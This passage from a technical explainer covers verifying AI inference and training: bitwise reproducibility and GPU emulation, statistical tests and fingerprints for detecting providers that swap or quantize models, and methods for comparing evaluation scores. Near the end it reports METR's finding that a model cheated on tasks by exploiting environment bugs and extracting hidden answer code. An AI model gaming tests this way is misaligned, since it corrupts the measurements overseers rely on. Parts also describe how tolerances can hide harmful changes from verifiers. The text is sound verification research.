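- the exact model of GPU
- the exact weights, in the compressed format in which the model runs
- how the prover divides the model among GPUs, both for reading prompts and for generating answers
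- the software versions and any custom kernels
- the batch size each time data passes through the model

Only the batch size changes often, and recording it takes one number per pass. Servers that process some prompts while generating answers to others also have to record the length and stage of each request.

The verifier can repeat the run on the same type of GPU or emulate that GPU on an ordinary processor. Cankaya's emulator reproduces each chip's arithmetic. The A100, for example, lines up a group of products with the largest one, cuts off whatever falls outside a 26-bit window and adds the rest as whole numbers. Cankaya ran the chip's exponential function on every possible 32-bit input and stored the results in a 4 GB table. Emulation is slow, but Cankaya estimates that a verifier checking only a random sample of the prover's work could do it with tens to hundreds of processors.

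Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The emulator exactly matched the feed-forward block, one of the model's two main kinds of layer, on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. It also matched attention, the other kind, across 71 million values for a 4,000-token text. These comparisons used CUTLASS, an NVIDIA kernel library, but PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, another NVIDIA library, whose code is secret. To predict cuBLAS's results, Cankaya catalogued which kernel it uses for each matrix size, and then matched those results on the A100 and L40S at every length tested.

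There were exceptions:

- On the L40, 16.7% of the feed-forward block's outputs still differed from those of cuBLAS at 8,000 tokens, because cuBLAS used a different kernel for one multiplication.
- On the H100, cuBLAS sometimes used kernels from a secret family called nvjet for texts under 250 tokens. At 100 tokens, 37.9% of the values from one multiplication differed.
- Kernels with atomic additions can't be emulated, because even the prover can't repeat their results.

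The emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Most leading models are of this type. Cankaya got identical results from repeated runs of three such models on real GPUs, and argues that emulating them would need no new kinds of arithmetic.

Exact emulation is valuable because ordinary hardware differences can hide cheating. When Cankaya compared outputs from an A100 and an H100 directly, changing the format of the compressed weights had an effect more than 20 times as large as the hardware noise. Changing the batch size had an effect no larger than the noise, so a prover could have processed unreported requests undetected. Exact matching can reveal a change in batch size, except when the model reads prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, because Cankaya found that batch size stopped affecting the results there.

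| Remedy | How results come to match | Reported cost | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Same order of addition at any load | 1.04 to 10.3 times the usual time per token | Same type of GPU and software |
| RepOps, 2025 version | Same order on every GPU | 1.6 to 4.7 times the time of 32-bit PyTorch | 32-bit precision, one GPU |
| Rounding log | Verifier copies the prover's close decisions | 1.2 to 1.4 times for the prover, 1.3 to 1.7 for the verifier, plus the log | Extra precision; untested on many machines |
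| Record and emulation | Verifier reproduces the prover's rounding | Almost none for the prover, slow emulation for the verifier | Inference without atomic additions |

The overheads are measured against different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods directly. For inference on known NVIDIA hardware, Cankaya's approach requires the least work from the prover. A client whose providers train on different GPUs can't use it and has to accept the overhead of a fixed order of operations or a log.

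### What remains hard for training

Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change. Many tokens contribute to the same change, so standard kernels often combine their contributions by atomic addition. *DASH* (2026) reports that forcing a fixed order in attention's backward pass can cut throughput by up to 37.9%, because cores wait for their turn to add. Scheduling the work so that cores finish closer to their turn made the fixed-order pass up to 1.28 times faster. DeepSeek avoids the wait by giving each group of cores its own running total and adding the totals in a fixed order at the end.

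A large run also has to add up proposed weight changes from many machines, each of which processes part of the data. The communication library that adds them chooses the order based on the number of GPUs, the message size and the network layout. A verifier with a smaller cluster will therefore get a different order unless the training software keeps the order fixed.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) extended RepOps to deal with this. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on a cluster so that someone with a single GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer can repeat any one step. They fixed the order in which machines combine their results, and made the order of the training data independent of the number of machines. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so dividing the work differently doesn't change it.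 Where hardware differs, they match the least capable device. For example, Apple GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same.

Much of the model's arithmetic uses 8-bit integers, which takes RepOps beyond its earlier limit of 32-bit precision. One device can't repeat the whole run in a reasonable time, so Donaghy and colleagues published the data, along with a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and invited many people to check a few steps each. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, put the training time at 5.2 to 6.8 times that of ordinary 16-bit training.

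Rhyner and colleagues' own method, CertiSum, adds less overhead and works across NVIDIA and AMD chips. The two companies' chips round low-precision sums differently even when they add in the same order, so fixing the order is not enough. CertiSum instead looks for sums that need no rounding, because these come out the same in any order on any chip.

Such sums are common in MXFP4, a format that stores each number in 4 bits and gives every block of 32 numbers a shared scale. The products have few significant digits, so a 32-bit total can often hold their sum exactly. To check this, CertiSum treats the products as whole-number multiples of a common unit. If their absolute values add up to less than 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, every subtotal fits in the 24 binary digits available. In Rhyner and colleagues' tests, 24 digits were enough for 99.2% of the results of matrix multiplications. The sum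 at the start of this section would fail the check, because 99,999,999 needs 27 binary digits. CertiSum recomputes failed cases with slower, exact arithmetic, and uses that arithmetic from the start for operations that rarely pass.

Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and got identical states on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200. On the AMD chips, the states stayed identical when they divided the work among GPUs in different ways. With larger inputs, training steps took 11.8 to 60.5% longer than in ordinary MXFP4 training, but the method was still faster than ordinary 16-bit training. With smaller inputs, steps took up to 77.3% longer than in ordinary MXFP4 training. This is the most promising result so far for parties with different hardware, but 200 steps are a tiny part of a full training run, and the method depends on a format that not every developer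 uses.

The overhead is much smaller when the verifier can copy the prover's hardware and layout. According to Rhyner and colleagues' survey of earlier systems, NVIDIA's Megatron Core training software can repeat a run bit for bit on an identical set-up with about 2% more running time. It does not provide matching results if the number of GPUs or the way they share the work changes.

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because one program usually generates the model's answers and another trains on them, and the two round differently. Xin and colleagues found that a standard trainer reproduced only 1.0 to 47.7% of the generator's token scores bit for bit. With Detent's kernels in both programs, the trainer reproduced all of them, and generating the answers took 3% longer. The researchers could also regenerate the answers from the recorded seeds. A verifier could likewise regenerate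 answers from the committed weights, prompts and seeds and compare them with the originals, which partly fills the gap that reinforcement learning leaves in commitment schemes.

### The burden of upkeep

A method that works today may stop working after the next software update. *LLM-42* objects that batch-invariant computing means "maintaining a parallel kernel stack solely for determinism", and that making those kernels fast takes separate work for each model and type of hardware. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) examined released kernels and found that they break batch invariance through several mechanisms, so fixing one is not enough.

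Engineers also can't tell whether two kernels agree by reading the code. Xin and colleagues had to measure it, and found that testing every configuration of one attention kernel would take a four-GPU machine almost five days. Detent avoids that exhaustive test, but someone has to rerun its analysis for each new deployment and software version. With emulation, the verifier has to update the emulator for new chips and libraries instead. PyTorch, for instance, has changed the order of addition in one of its standard operations between versions.

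Developers have their own reasons to bear some of this burden. Repeatable runs make faults easier to find, and *DASH* describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. Matching arithmetic can also keep reinforcement learning stable. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, training collapsed with the standard software but stayed stable with Detent. But a developer gets these benefits by repeating runs on its own current machines, and gains little from matching results from a rival's chips or reproducing a run from three years ago.

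For a single contract, the parties can archive the software and keep a few GPUs of the right type until the audit ends. Under a treaty that lasts for decades, someone would have to preserve old hardware or maintain emulators for it. A more immediate problem for an outside evaluator is that the developer can change its servers' kernels and GPUs without notice.

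## Comparing model outputs when exact matching is not possible

Suppose the client now pays a company to run its letter-writing model, and the company won't fix its kernels or record its batch sizes. A verifier that repeats a request will get slightly different numbers even if the company is honest, so it has to check whether rounding noise could explain the difference.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) treats the comparison of outputs as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the prover followed the specification, so its output differs from the verifier's recomputation only by numerical noise. The alternative is that it departed from the specification, for instance by running another model, storing the weights at lower precision or changing how it picks tokens. The verifier calculates a score for how far the two outputs diverge and flags the prover if the score exceeds a threshold.

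### Setting the threshold

The verifier calibrates the threshold by running the specified model on machines it trusts, scoring those runs as if a prover had submitted them, and measuring how widely the scores vary. If it scores 10,000 honest batches of output and puts the threshold just below the 100th-highest score, about 1% of honest batches will cause a false alarm. The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on the penalty for a mismatch.

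Deciding which runs count as honest is harder. A verifier that calibrates on one type of GPU may flag honest provers that use another. If it pools runs from several GPUs and software packages, the tolerance widens to fit the noisiest, and a dishonest prover can hide any deviation smaller than that noise. A prover that plans to cheat therefore has a reason to argue for including noisy set-ups.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler method for everyday use. The verifier makes a small, known change to its own reference set-up, such as storing some intermediate values in 8 bits, and measures how far the outputs diverge. It then accepts any prover whose outputs diverge from the reference by no more than that amount. The threshold reflects how much degradation the client will tolerate, and the verifier doesn't have to test every machine an honest prover might use.

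### Token-DiFR: checking each choice of token

Comparing complete answers word by word is of little use once two runs have picked different tokens. To avoid this problem, the verifier in Token-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' main method, feeds the prover's finished answer to a trusted copy of the model and checks which token the copy would have picked at each position, given the prover's earlier tokens. This is also faster than generating the answer again, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel, 3 to 5 times as fast as it can write them.

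The two parties also need the same randomness. Many programs add a random number to each token's score, called its logit, and pick the token with the highest total. They draw these numbers from the Gumbel distribution, which makes the chance of picking each token equal to its probability under the model. Before adding the numbers, the programs multiply them by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If both parties start from the same seed, they add the same random numbers, and only differences in the logits can change an honest prover's choice.

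The check works as follows:

1. The client sends a prompt with a seed, and the prover returns an answer.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through its trusted copy and obtains the logits at every position.
3. It regenerates the Gumbel numbers from the seed and adds them to the logits.
4. At each position, it takes the highest total and subtracts the total for the token that the prover reported. The result is the gap, which is zero if the verifier would have picked the same token.
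5. It caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the threshold.

Here are two invented positions from one of the client's letters, with the temperature set to 1:

| Token | Logit | Gumbel number | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "agreement" (verifier's choice) | 8.20 | 0.41 | 8.61 | |
| "contract" (prover's token) | 7.90 | 0.68 | 8.58 | 0.03 |
| "terminate" (verifier's choice) | 9.10 | 0.35 | 9.45 | |
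| "end" (prover's token) | 7.80 | −0.45 | 7.35 | 2.10 |

A rounding difference of just 0.03 between the logits could have made the prover choose "contract". For rounding to explain "end", the logits would have to be off by 2.1 relative to each other. In Karvonen and colleagues' honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B on H200 GPUs, about one token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.12 and one in 10,000 had a gap above 1.93, so a gap of 2.1 is rare, while 0.03 is unremarkable. They also ran the model with 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. Gaps of 2.1 or more then occurred at between one and ten tokens in 1,000, at least ten times as often as in honest runs.

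Even so, one large gap doesn't prove cheating. If gaps occur independently, an honest 300-token answer has about a 3% chance of containing one above 1.93. If the other 298 tokens in the client's letter match, the average gap is 2.13 / 300 = 0.007, before any capping. The 4-bit runs averaged 0.04, so the letter as a whole looks much more like honest output than 4-bit output.

### How many tokens a verifier needs

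Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with about a million tokens of output per set-up. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, about 99% of tokens matched in every honest set-up, and 92% matched with 4-bit weights. Even when the prover used the wrong seed, 76 to 79% matched, because one token often has nearly all the probability. The share of matching tokens is therefore a coarse measure, and the size of the gaps adds useful information.

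The researchers measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen cheating batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B-A3B, their hardest model, the headline AUC was 0.9993 with 300 tokens, but this includes thresholds that would cause many false alarms. When they counted only false-alarm rates below 1%, the figure was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000. Cheating was harder to detect when only the model's working memory of earlier tokens was stored in 8 bits, and detecting it took up to 10,000 tokens.

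Mixing hardware or software weakened the results for this model. When the prover and verifier both used H200s and vLLM, 99.9% of honest tokens matched. The share fell to 97% when an honest prover used an A100 and to 95% when it used an H200 with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM. The honest Hugging Face runs had an average gap of 0.06, larger than the 0.05 that 4-bit weights produced under vLLM.

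When hardware and software matched, Karvonen and colleagues' standard score detected 4-bit weights, the 8-bit working memory, and a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, all within a few thousand tokens. Against their main honest pool, which mixed GPUs but left out the Hugging Face runs, it still detected the 4-bit weights but not the temperature change. After they added the Hugging Face runs, it also struggled to detect the 8-bit working memory. A verifier that can learn which GPU and software the prover uses should therefore calibrate on that combination alone.

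Averaging can also hide rare faults. In one test, the software picked at random between the top two tokens at 1% of positions, regardless of their logits. Against the mixed pool, the average gap did not reveal this fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a score that counted only the very largest gaps separated the faulty runs perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A verifier can run both tests with little extra work, but must calibrate them together to keep the overall false-alarm rate down.

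Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, the prover's sampling code and control of the seed. So an outsider can't use it on a model whose weights are secret, but the developer can use it to check its own servers. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested it with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

At temperature zero, sampling doesn't use random numbers, so the verifier doesn't need a seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this in November 2025 to check five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public. Groq's output was close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's was close to the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of them were using an older template for the text around each user's message, which probably explains much of the difference. A high divergence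 score shows that the prover and verifier ran different specifications, possibly only because they hadn't agreed on a template. A low score at temperature zero is also limited evidence, because a dishonest prover could process such requests more faithfully than ordinary ones.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

A matching token gives Token-DiFR little information, and most tokens match even when the prover cheats. Activations, the values inside the model, differ slightly at every token, so they provide evidence much faster. But they take up a lot of space. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) calculates that storing only the last layer's activations for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens would take 6.7 terabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model.

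TOPLOC reduces this to a fingerprint of 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The prover takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer and encodes their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares its values with the encoded ones. Ong and colleagues chose large activations because rounding affects them less. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and significant digits. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096. At 16-bit precision, TOPLOC accepts a fingerprint if no more than 38 exponents differ and the significant digits are close enough on average.

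Activation-DiFR instead compresses the activations with a random matrix, which both parties generate from a shared seed. Multiplying the activations by this matrix turns thousands of numbers into a handful. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so if the short lists are far apart, the original activations were too. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.9997 from two tokens, and perfectly from four. They needed 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

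Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision in their experiments without a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues, who propose a competing method, object that TOPLOC uses the same thresholds for every model and so misses small changes such as quantization. When they calibrated TOPLOC's measurements separately for each model, they detected 4-bit quantization within a few tokens, so the weakness seems to be in the fixed thresholds rather than the fingerprint itself.

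A fingerprint shows that a text is consistent with a model, but not that the model wrote it. If an employee of the company writes one of the client's letters without using the model, the company can still run the letter through the correct model and record genuine activations. These will match the verifier's because both parties processed the same text with the same weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes such fingerprints as proofs of reconstructability rather than of authentic generation. Only a check on how the prover chose the tokens, such as Token-DiFR, addresses where the text came from.

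How serious this is depends on the prover's motive. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a prover hoping to save money gains nothing, because it has to run the correct model anyway to produce the fingerprint. This is a slight overstatement, since processing a finished text takes less computing time than generating it. Having to run the correct model doesn't deter a prover that wants to control the text's content. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a language model by reinforcement learning on many untrusted machines, using TOPLOC to check the computation and separate tests to check the sampling.

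### Tests that need only the answers

An outside evaluator often has no fingerprints and no control over the seed, but can still collect many answers and compare them statistically with answers from a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes this as a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution.

Their preferred test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose that, on average, two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 of 50 positions, as do two answers from the service under test, but an answer from the copy and an answer from the service agree at only 9. The distance between the two sets of answers is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. For identical models it would be about zero. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the verifier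 shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets are at least that far apart.

Gao and colleagues ran their test on 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers each and a 5% false-alarm rate. The test detected quantized and watermarked versions of a model with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. A harder version of the test, which compared characters instead of tokens, always detected the substitution of a different model, except within the Llama family, where it missed some swaps about a quarter of the time.

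In the summer of 2024, researchers applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than $1 each, and flagged 11. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance alone would flag one or two. The services have probably changed since then, but the result shows that undisclosed differences were common. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same family of tests to AI agents by comparing which tools they choose.

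*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also uses a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, the verifier collects one answer from the service and typically 100 from the copy, then ranks the service's answer among them by how likely its tokens are under the copy. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so the ranks should be evenly spread over many prompts. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this test can't reliably distinguish 8-bit from unquantized models. The paper does not test the method against a prover that knows how the audit works.

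These tests examine typical behaviour, so they can easily miss a backdoor that no test prompt triggers. A pass is also weak evidence if the test uses too few answers, because such a test will pass almost anything. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) addresses the second problem with an equivalence test based on the same measure of distance. The test assumes that the two sets of answers differ by more than a stated margin, which the verifier must choose, and accepts them as equivalent only if the answers contradict that assumption.

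### Auditing a model with secret weights

All of these methods require a trusted copy of the model or trusted samples from it, which a client of a secret commercial model usually lacks. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the prover supplies the evidence instead. It publishes a commitment to its weights and commits to its logits as it answers each request. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After receiving the answers, the auditor asks for a cryptographic proof of how far the logits were from those of an ideal, full-precision version of the committed model. The ideal version has to follow the same token choices so that the two are comparable.

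The proof reveals the distances but not the weights. Over many requests, a substituted model shifts the distances upwards, and lower precision spreads them more widely. The method can also detect a prover that bills for more hidden reasoning tokens than it generated, which the answer alone wouldn't reveal. The commitment doesn't show that the committed model is the one the prover advertised, so someone still has to check that, for example by evaluating the committed model.

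Proofs take a lot of computation, so the auditor asks for only a few. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a prover cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches only 1% of dishonest answers. Each audit has a 0.1% chance of catching the prover, so about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. That many audits add little work for a large service, and Guo and colleagues' prototype reduced output by about 1%.

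The low overhead depends on the assumption that the prover wants to save or make money and cheats on at least 10% of requests. A prover that wants to alter the answers it sends to one customer would cheat far less often, so the audits would probably miss it.

| Method | What the verifier needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, sampling code and a shared seed | Small changes, if the honest runs mix hardware |
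| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | Weights, and fingerprints recorded by the prover | Text that the model did not write |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers, and trusted samples to compare them with | 16-bit in place of 32-bit weights; rare behaviour |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Answers, and a trusted copy of the model | 8-bit quantization; rare behaviour |
| IMMACULATE | Commitments and proofs from the prover | Cheating on a small share of requests |

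### Does any tolerance leave room for cheating?

Any tolerance allows a prover to make small deliberate changes, and whether those changes could do harm depends largely on numerical precision. The usual 16-bit format for language models, bfloat16, has 8 significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits, while a 32-bit number has about seven decimal digits.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares, at different numerical precisions, the error from recomputing honest runs with the size of deliberate changes that alter the model's output. In the system it describes, the prover commits to the activations that pass between groups of layers, and secure hardware on the prover's premises later recomputes selected groups and accepts small differences. In bfloat16, many harmful changes were about as small as the honest error, so no threshold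 could exclude them without flagging many honest runs. At 32 bits, the honest error was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and fell well below the smallest harmful change the researchers found. They conclude that 32 bits is the minimum for checking inference.

Tampering with the weights during fine-tuning was easier to distinguish from noise, because harmful weight changes were orders of magnitude larger than the honest error, even in bfloat16.

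The 32-bit result is encouraging, but a cleverer adversary might find smaller harmful changes than Jin and colleagues did. 32-bit weights also take up twice as much memory as 16-bit ones, and few commercial services use them. Jin and colleagues point out that even in bfloat16, a prover would struggle to work out a harmful change while a customer waits for an answer. They don't count this time pressure as a security guarantee, and it offers less protection for an evaluation that runs overnight.

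The objection matters less to a client worried about cost-cutting. A cheaper model or lower precision affects almost every answer, and the small differences add up over thousands of tokens until they exceed the threshold. A check that tolerates small differences can also sharply limit how much information a prover hides in its output. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, for one 30-billion-parameter model, a check like Token-DiFR would let a server smuggle out less than 0.5% of the information it could without the check.

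The objection is much stronger when a single altered answer could do serious harm, because the verifier can't wait for evidence to accumulate. It needs a bitwise match on the requests it checks, even if that means persuading the prover to use repeatable kernels or record its set-up.

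## Comparing evaluation scores from separate evaluators

Evaluators seldom exchange seeds or activations. Each tests a model on a set of questions and publishes a score, and a client or regulator has to decide whether two such scores agree. It can do this in four steps:

1. Confirm that both evaluators had the same model.
2. Compare their specifications.
3. Compare their results question by question.
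4. Test whether chance could explain the gap between the scores.

The statistics come last because a test can show that two scores differ but not why. If one evaluator allowed web search and the other didn't, that alone could explain a gap between their scores.

The model identity tests in the previous section cover the first step, but many evaluators lack the weights or trusted samples those tests require. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, published guidance for outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance advises them to try a few questions first, check that the results roughly match published scores such as the developer's, and investigate any large discrepancy.

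This check is weak because the Network suggests an exploratory set of only about two to five questions. If a model can answer 62% of questions, its score on five of them has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so the check will catch a broken set-up but not a slightly degraded one. It can also bias the result. An evaluator that looks for bugs only when its score falls below the developer's will fix errors that lower the score and miss those that raise it.

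In the second step, some differences between specifications turn out to be deliberate. The Network wants evaluators always to score answers by the same rules, but lets them obtain the answers in different ways depending on their purpose. An evaluator that wants to know the most a model can do may tune the prompt to that model, while one that wants to compare several models may give them all the same prompt. Their scores can differ and both be right because they measure different things.

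The guidance builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge.

Tuning can also leave the evaluators with few questions in common. As a rule of thumb, the Network recommends using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. If two evaluators each set aside a random quarter of 500 questions, each reports on 125, but they share only about 31. The third step is possible only if they agree on the split when they commit to the test items.

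### Testing the gap question by question

Suppose two evaluators ask a model the same 500 questions, and A reports a score of 62% while B reports 57%. If the scores came from separate samples of questions, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.57 × 0.43 / 500), or 3.1 points. The 5-point gap would be 1.6 standard errors, below the usual cutoff of 1.96, so chance could explain it.

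But the samples aren't separate. A hard question lowers both scores, so an unlucky draw of hard questions can't explain why one score is lower than the other. Lining up the results removes this source of noise:

| | B marked it right | B marked it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A marked it right | 275 | 35 |
| A marked it wrong | 10 | 180 |

The evaluators agree on 455 questions, so the gap between their scores comes entirely from the other 45. A gave the higher score on 35 of these and B on 10. If only chance separated the evaluators, each would be equally likely to give the higher score on any of these questions, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √45, or 6.7. The actual difference is 25, which is 3.7 standard deviations. A fair coin tossed 45 times gives a split at least this uneven about once in 4,000 tries.

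This is a paired test, known as McNemar's test. It shows that the evaluators differ systematically, although nothing looked unusual from their separate error bars. It assumes that the questions are independent, so it exaggerates the evidence if, for example, 20 questions about the same document all depend on whether the harness loaded it.

When two evaluators' results disagree, the number of disagreements matters less than how often each evaluator has the higher score. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report on joint tests by the Network's members, describes running two models ten times on each of 79 computer-security tasks. One model solved 45 of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so on 39. Two honest evaluators who each ran such a test once would disagree on many tasks, but each should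 record the success in about half of those disagreements.

### "No significant difference" is not agreement

Suppose A and B had used only 50 questions and their scores had differed on seven, with A's higher on five and B's higher on two. The gap would be 6 points, but only 1.1 standard deviations on the paired test. They might report that their scores don't differ significantly, but a 90% confidence interval for the gap would run from −2.6 to 14.6 points, so the evidence is compatible with both perfect agreement and a gap of 14 points. An evaluator that wants to appear to agree therefore has a reason to run few questions.

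The equivalence test described in the previous section for model outputs also works for scores. With a margin of 3 points, the evaluators accept the scores as equivalent only if the data rule out a gap of 3 points or more in either direction. If each direction is tested at a 5% error rate, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −3 and 3.

| Questions | Disagreements (A's way, B's way) | Gap | Paired test | 90% interval | Result with a 3-point margin |
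|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 35, 10 | 5.0 points | 3.7 | 2.8 to 7.2 | Different, not shown equivalent |
| 500 | 24, 21 | 0.6 points | 0.4 | −1.6 to 2.8 | Equivalent |
| 50 | 5, 2 | 6.0 points | 1.1 | −2.6 to 14.6 | Unresolved |

In the original example, the scores fail the equivalence test. The interval starts at 2.8, so the evaluators know that their scores differ, but they can't quite conclude that the gap is larger than 3 points and therefore big enough to matter.

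Whoever sets the margin for agreement between the scores has to choose it before seeing them, or they could widen it until the scores passed. The margin should depend on how the client will use the result. A 3-point gap hardly matters if the client only wants to know whether a model is better than guessing, but it matters a great deal if a contract requires a score of 60%.

Confirming equivalence also takes more data than people tend to expect. If A and B disagree on 9% of questions and their true scores are identical, a test with 500 questions and a 3-point margin will confirm equivalence only about 45% of the time. Raising this to 80% would take about 860 questions. Failing the test is therefore a reason to collect more data and shouldn't by itself count as evidence against either evaluator.

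### How measurement laboratories compare results

Laboratories that measure physical quantities have a routine for this. Several of them measure the same object, such as a reference weight, and each reports a value x and an expanded uncertainty U. The range from x − U to x + U should contain the true value with about 95% confidence, so U is usually about two standard errors. The E_n score for two laboratories is

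E_n = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

The results count as compatible if E_n lies between −1 and 1.

Whether evaluators A and B pass depends on what U includes. Both used the same questions, so U should measure how much a score changes when someone repeats the test on those questions. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, U is 2 points for each evaluator and E_n is 1.8, a clear failure. With a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the highest that Bjarnason and colleagues found, E_n is 0.98, which just passes. The ordinary standard errors of the scores mostly reflect which questions happened to be in the test. Using them would make U 4.3 points for A and 4.4 for B, and E_n would be 5 / 6.2 = 0.8, a pass.

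AI evaluators would therefore have to supply several things before the score meant much:

- An uncertainty for each result that covers grading errors and choices in the harness as well as random variation.
- A shared rule about which sources of error to include, and how to treat the ones the evaluators have in common.
- Evidence that the uncertainty is realistic, since an evaluator that claims ±20 points will be compatible with nearly everyone.
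- A model that stays unchanged while every evaluator tests it.

The Network asks evaluators to report standard errors or confidence intervals. This helps, but an interval computed from the spread of right and wrong answers doesn't account for errors in grading or set-up that affect every question.

NIST's report AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate the chance of a correct answer from a language model's ability and the question's difficulty. Fitting one separates the variation in scores by source. NIST illustrates the approach with 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, and reports that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. It can't estimate the effect of a harness if all the data come from one harness, so evaluators would have to vary the harness deliberately and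 include it in the statistical model.

### How scoring rules and harnesses change a score

Two recent cases show why a complete uncertainty would sometimes have to be enormous. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The estimates use the same set of attempts and differ only in how METR treats cheating:

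| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a long time horizon, which explains the very wide interval.

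Two evaluators with identical transcripts could therefore report time horizons that differ by a factor of 24. The first two intervals in the table overlap, so someone comparing the stated uncertainties might judge the two results compatible, even though the whole difference comes from the rule for scoring cheating. METR doesn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators who agree on the rule could still report different scores.

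In the other case, the harnesses differed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions that scores models on how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored up to 62.7% in the organisation's Standard harness and up to 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness.

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. With these features, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the model's scores, which ranged from 96.7 to 99.9% across six reasoning settings, compared with 17.5 to 62.7% in the Standard harness.

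ARC Prize uses the two results to answer different questions. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface, so it is fairer for comparing companies. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, but people who repeat the scores may leave the labels out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

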